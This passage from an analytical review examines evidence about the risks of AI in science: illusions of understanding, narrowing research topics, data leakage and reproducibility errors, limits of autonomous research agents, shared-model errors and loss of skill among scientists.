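Messeri and Crockett argue that these roles appeal because AI promises to make scientists more productive and more objective. They think this promise leads scientists to treat a tool as a trusted colleague. They cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, called for deliberation or came with a heavy workload, conditions that often apply to research.

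Another premise of these warnings is that people easily mistake knowledge they can look up for knowledge they have. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it more highly, without any basis for doing so. In another, students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

The last premise concerns whole fields of research. A farmer who plants a single crop works efficiently, but one pest can destroy the harvest. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to encourage two similar *monocultures* in science. In a *monoculture of knowing*, researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. In a *monoculture of knowers*, AI tools replace people whose different backgrounds and training would have helped them spot different mistakes. Scientists would then produce more while understanding less,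 and three illusions would keep them from noticing.

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan mention a good example in their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a submission to two US senators. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the motions of the planets with models that put the Earth at the centre. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. If $\mathbf m$ and $\mathbf e$ are the positions of Mars and the Earth relative to the Sun, an observer on Earth sees Mars in the direction

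$$\mathbf m - \mathbf e$$

An Earth-centred model can produce the same result with two circles. A point travels around the Earth on a circle the size of Mars's orbit, and Mars travels around that point on a circle the size of the Earth's orbit. If the real orbits were perfect circles, both models would put Mars in the same place every night, so an astronomer could predict its position perfectly and still be wrong about the solar system.

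The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is the belief that researchers are testing every kind of hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit their tools. Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from the social sciences. When online studies became popular, researchers increasingly asked people to describe themselves instead of observing their behavior, because questionnaires are easier to put online. A study of generosity can then become a study of how generous people say they are. Simulated participants, who can only answer questions, would push research further in that direction.

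The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it represents all of them. Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* describes how computer scientists used ChatGPT to simulate participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience study, which began in 1961. Milgram's participants gave what they believed were painful electric shocks when an authority figure told them to. Of the simulated participants, 75 percent gave shocks of 300 volts or more, much as people had. The simulation is probably not a neutral measurement of human nature, though it looks like one. Milgram's study is famous, so ChatGPT's training text very probably included the results, along with the views of whoever wrote most of that text.

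Messeri and Crockett's paper is a conceptual argument, and the experiments it cites mostly tested students and members of the public. They list whether expertise protects scientists as an open question. The practitioners of causal inference usually followed a coding agent's arbitrary choices, which is some evidence that expertise doesn't protect scientists much.

Their claim that better models won't remove these risks is only partly convincing. A more accurate tool gives its users less reason to check, but how much they understand also depends on what the tool returns. SciExplorer returns an equation that a physicist can examine. An agent can also run an experiment to distinguish between two explanations, which a trained predictor can't do. The explanation can still be wrong even when the predictions are good, as often happened in *DiscoverPhysics*.

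### Does AI use narrow research?

The best-known measurement of a monoculture comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it found 310,957 among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A second model turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of papers at the points $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, with average position $c$, the *knowledge extent* is the distance from $c$ to the furthest paper:

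$$\text{KE} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c\rVert$$

For instance, four papers at positions 1, 2, 3 and 6 on a line have an average position of 3 and a knowledge extent of 3.

Hao and colleagues found that the median knowledge extent was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers, meaning that they covered a narrower range of topics. This was true in all six sciences studied and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another. The study also found that AI use is concentrated in areas where data are plentiful.

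Hao and colleagues conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but their comparison of AI papers with other papers doesn't establish that. AI papers make up only 0.75 percent of the total, so they could cover less ground without the rest of science covering any less. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, would probably also lie closer together than papers in general, partly because their abstracts use the same words. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully identify cause and effect. One of their results is also evidence against their conclusion, since the later work that cites an AI paper covers 3.46 percent more ground on average than the work that cites a non-AI paper.

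In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) found a similar concentration in 227 million works from all fields, though they used the same catalogue of publications, OpenAlex. AI-based works covered fewer topics, relied more on established statistical methods and received more citations. In most fields, journals also retracted them more often, which could mean that they contain more errors or get more scrutiny.

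Research on a narrow range of topics can still be original. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored over one million papers for creativity, based on novelty and citations combined. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. Researchers who used an existing AI model as a tool did best at combining known ideas, while those who adapted a model to their problem introduced relatively more new terms. The AI papers' lead may come partly from their higher citation counts, and Castro-Torres and colleagues consider this extra attention unwarranted.

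*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), the study with the best design, suggests that a specialist tool can broaden research. After researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold's predictions in July 2021, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins that already had one. Laboratories kept determining structures at almost the same rate, so the predictions didn't replace experiments.

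AlphaFold supplied information about neglected proteins, whereas many AI methods need plentiful existing data, so the effect on a field seems to depend on the tool. None of this is good evidence about generalist agents, because Hao and colleagues' data mostly cover older methods such as image-recognition networks. Their early results for language models show a similar pattern.

### Easy modelling and weak checks

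The second warning is Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, published in *Nature* in April 2025. They say that AI could do more harm than good in science without clear protocols to catch errors. In their response to the senators two months later, they explain how this could happen. AI tools let researchers build models without the expertise to build them properly. Reviewers often lack that expertise too and rarely read the code, so errors get into print and other researchers build on them.

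Most of their evidence concerns leakage between test and training data. Suppose a program classifies 60 percent of unfamiliar enzymes correctly. If 30 percent of the test enzymes were also in its training data, and it gets all of those right, it will score $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 72\%$.

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan counted at least 294 studies with leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They examined one field themselves, civil war prediction, where complex models had seemed to beat older statistical methods, scoring well over 90 percent on a measure where guessing gives 50. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did no better than the older methods.

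A case from biology shows how easily such errors get past reviewers. Thomas (2025) recounts in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that researchers trained a model on 22 million enzymes, used it to predict the functions of 450 unknown ones, and published the results in *Nature Communications*. According to *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026), an enzyme specialist, de Crécy-Lagard, then found hundreds of errors. A public database already listed 135 of the "novel" enzymes. The model had also assigned the same narrow function to 12 different enzymes and predicted that one *E. coli* enzyme makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* doesn't make. De Crécy-Lagard had great difficulty getting the correction published.

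In an earlier essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop that makes the problem worse. Researchers who expect too much of AI look for a mistake when their model does badly, but not when it does well. The inflated results raise everyone's expectations, and careful researchers then struggle to publish because their scores are lower. Corrections rarely break the loop. After a study fails to replicate, only 3 percent of the papers that cite it mention the failed replication.

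Weak baselines can also make AI look better than it is. One example is the comparison of ERA with `quad()` on integrals chosen because `quad()` fails on them. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a researcher describes exaggerated claims about AI in one subfield.

This is strong evidence that serious errors are widespread, but it doesn't give an overall error rate, because the list consists of reviews that looked for errors. The evidence is much weaker for the response's larger claim, that AI adoption may be slowing science down. Narayanan and Kapoor cite signs of slower progress, such as a falling share of disruptive discoveries, but they accept that output and progress began to diverge before AI was in wide use. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, compares faster research to adding lanes to a highway where a tollbooth causes the delay. That comparison suggests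 AI could fail to speed science up, but not that it slows science down. To show that AI does harm, its critics would have to show that it adds errors or draws effort away from better work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scientists already have more than enough reason to adopt AI. They cite an early version of Hao and colleagues' study, in which AI users published 67 percent more papers and became team leaders four years sooner. In the published version, AI users publish about three times as many papers but become team leaders only 1.37 years sooner, so these estimates depend heavily on the method.

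Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, have the opposite worry, that scientists may be missing some of AI's benefits by relying on smaller models. In their analysis of half a million papers, those that use larger models appear in higher-impact journals, but this might be because better-funded groups use larger models.

To help prevent errors, the two Princeton researchers led a group of 19 researchers that wrote REFORMS, a 32-item checklist covering eight common kinds of mistake. They also want funders to pay for training, reproducibility studies and software that detects errors, and to protect research on questions that AI methods can't address. They think researchers can avoid the vast majority of errors if they know what to look for.

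Generalist agents could make such checks much easier. In the society of 936 agents, the agent editor quickly found serious faults by reading the submissions' code. But agents also make such faults, often in ways that don't show in the finished paper, so the check has to be independent of the agent that did the work.

### Are agents built for discovery?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on language-model agents to make discoveries on their own. They accept that agents are useful assistants, and they exempt mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds. They argue that in the natural sciences agents have four faults that come from how developers train and use them, so larger models and better scaffolds won't be enough to fix these faults. Their running example is the search for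 a solid electrolyte, the material that carries charged atoms between the two ends of a battery with no liquid inside.

People decide what an AI agent optimises, and they may choose a problem because it is easy to measure. Treating whatever is easy to measure as all that matters is called the *McNamara fallacy*, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who became known for judging the Vietnam War by numbers such as enemy deaths. For example, a program can readily optimise an electrolyte's calculated conductivity, but it is harder to score whether a factory could make the material, which may matter more.

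This describes program searches well, since they need a score. It is less true of the swarms that Gusev and Bernal Neira gave only a topic, because those agents picked their own problems. However, most of that work was theoretical, and the agents may have preferred problems whose answers they could check.

*Missing knowledge of practice and failure.* Journals publish few failed experiments, and papers leave out much of the know-how of laboratory work, so models can't learn either from the literature. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a program on unpublished failed syntheses. The program then outperformed experienced chemists at predicting the conditions for making new compounds. This shows that the missing knowledge is valuable, but also that a program can learn from it when someone supplies it.

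An agent with its own equipment can gather some of this knowledge, as the one that commissioned a spectrometer did. This is much less practical when each attempt to make a material takes months.

Agents must also notice when a result contradicts their beliefs. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues that covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent. The language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for only 1.5 percent.

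Bisht and colleagues take this as evidence that better scaffolds won't solve the problem. It also suggests that better models might, which weakens their case. In *DiscoverPhysics*, for example, GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5.4.

Earlier research found that models give less varied answers after developers adjust them, late in training, towards answers that human raters prefer. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four developers the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and had each model write ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. They then turned the hypotheses into vectors and scored how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. Hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72 for the materials papers and 0.76 for the biology papers. Hypotheses from different developers' models averaged 0.64 and 0.69.

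They also calculated the *Vendi score*, an estimate of how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten completely unrelated ones score 10. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and one from each of ten models scored only 3.6. This isn't independent evidence, because the score is calculated from similarities between the hypotheses. If every pair among the ten has the same similarity $s$, it equals

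$$\exp(-a\ln a - 9\,b\ln b), \qquad a=\frac{1+9s}{10},\quad b=\frac{1-s}{10}$$

With $s = 0.72$ this gives 3.1, and with $s = 0.64$ it gives 3.8, close to the reported scores.

A laboratory therefore seems to gain little variety by asking ten models instead of one. It is less clear why the models' hypotheses are similar, because the experiment didn't compare models before and after preference training. It also didn't include people, and ten scientists asked to extend the same paper would write about the same materials, so their hypotheses would resemble one another too.

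*Tests without physical experiments.* Many benchmarks require only a single answer, and a model may score well for the wrong reasons. In one study, models reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the images. Even accurate calculations may not lead to a useful material. DeepMind's GNoME, a specialist tool, proposed 2.2 million crystal structures, of which other researchers had independently made 736 by the time of publication. Nobody had tried to make most of the structures, so these figures don't give a success rate. But when Cheetham and Seshadri assessed the proposals for novelty, feasibility and usefulness, the overwhelming majority failed at least one criterion.

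The claim about benchmarks is less true than it was. *DiscoverPhysics* and LongChang require many rounds of experiments, though only simulated ones, and agents have worked with real spectrometers and optical equipment. Bisht and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that current agents have no mechanism for using physical results to revise the models behind their predictions. The agent that studied glowing defects in boron nitride used real measurements to reject models that fitted well but predicted badly.

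Some of their remedies would change how developers train agents. Scientific simulators would check the agents' answers, records of failed experiments would fill gaps in the training data, and the last stage of training would preserve a variety of ideas. Another remedy is an explicit record of the agent's beliefs, which it would update after each result. Suppose an agent is 80 percent sure of a hypothesis and gets a result that would occur 5 percent of the time if the hypothesis were true and 50 percent of the time if it were false. Its confidence should fall to

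$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.5}\approx 0.29$$

The robot scientist Adam already worked this way in yeast genetics. EpiCompass's tree of hypotheses improved a language model's predictions but not its explanations, so such a record probably helps but is not enough.

Bisht and colleagues would also require agents to register every hypothesis publicly before testing it. This would reveal how many ideas an agent tried before one succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor think preregistration has a patchy record in human science, but an agent could register a hypothesis automatically, without the extra work that puts people off.

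Bisht and colleagues make a good case that current agents need people. They cite a controlled study by Bianchi and colleagues in which people and AI working together produced the best scientific work, and quality fell under full automation. They have much less evidence that agents built on better models will still need people.

### Risks by type of system

| Risk | Specialist tool | Generalist agent |
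|---|---|---|
| One error affects many fields | Low, because it serves one class of problem | High, if many fields use the same model |
| The method changes between runs | Usually low | High |
| Use outside the valid range | High, because most tools return an answer anyway | Lower if the agent checks, but it can also misuse a tool |
| Opaque results | High for trained networks, low for simple equations | The code is readable, but the stated reasons may be wrong |

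Crockett told Scientific American that an error in a model used across many domains could have widespread effects. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of making a particular mistake. If they work independently, on average one makes the mistake, and the other nine can show that its result is wrong. If all ten depend on a model that has a 10 percent chance of containing the mistake, the average number of wrong results is the same, but either all ten are wrong or none is, so replication among them would never reveal the error. Switching to another developer's model may help only a little, given how similar the models' hypotheses were.

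Variation between runs can alert users to errors. If two runs of SciExplorer produce different laws, the user knows that at least one is wrong, but may keep the more appealing one without testing either. When a specialist tool is wrong, it often gives the same wrong answer every time, and users can mistake this consistency for reliability.

Specialist tools are more dangerous when users don't know their limits. The fitting program for the lopsided reactor always identifies the cooling as the cause, and the enzyme model named a function whether or not the evidence supported it. A generalist agent may notice that a tool doesn't suit the problem, but it may also give a sound tool a meaningless input, as Anubuddhi did in its rubidium simulation. An agent that calls specialist tools can therefore fail because of the tools' limits or because of its own bad inputs.

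Researchers have documented far more errors from specialist tools, but this doesn't mean those tools are riskier. Scientists have used them for longer, and other scientists have had time to find the mistakes.

### Loss of skill

In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026), Trotta reports that a colleague can now do in a day what used to take three months, by describing code to a language model instead of writing it. Trotta wants scientists to restrain their use of AI so that research continues to advance human knowledge. Someone who skips three months of programming misses whatever they would have learned from it, which matters more for a student than for an experienced researcher who can already program.

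Hao and colleagues found that teams behind AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. Smaller teams could mean fewer places to learn research. However, junior scientists who used AI were more likely than others to become project leaders, and did so sooner. These figures measure career advancement, and people could advance faster while learning less.

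The education experiment that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite comes closer to measuring skill, but it involved students doing exercises rather than scientists doing research. A more direct test would have researchers analyse new data without AI after relying on it for a year, and compare them with colleagues who had worked without it that year.
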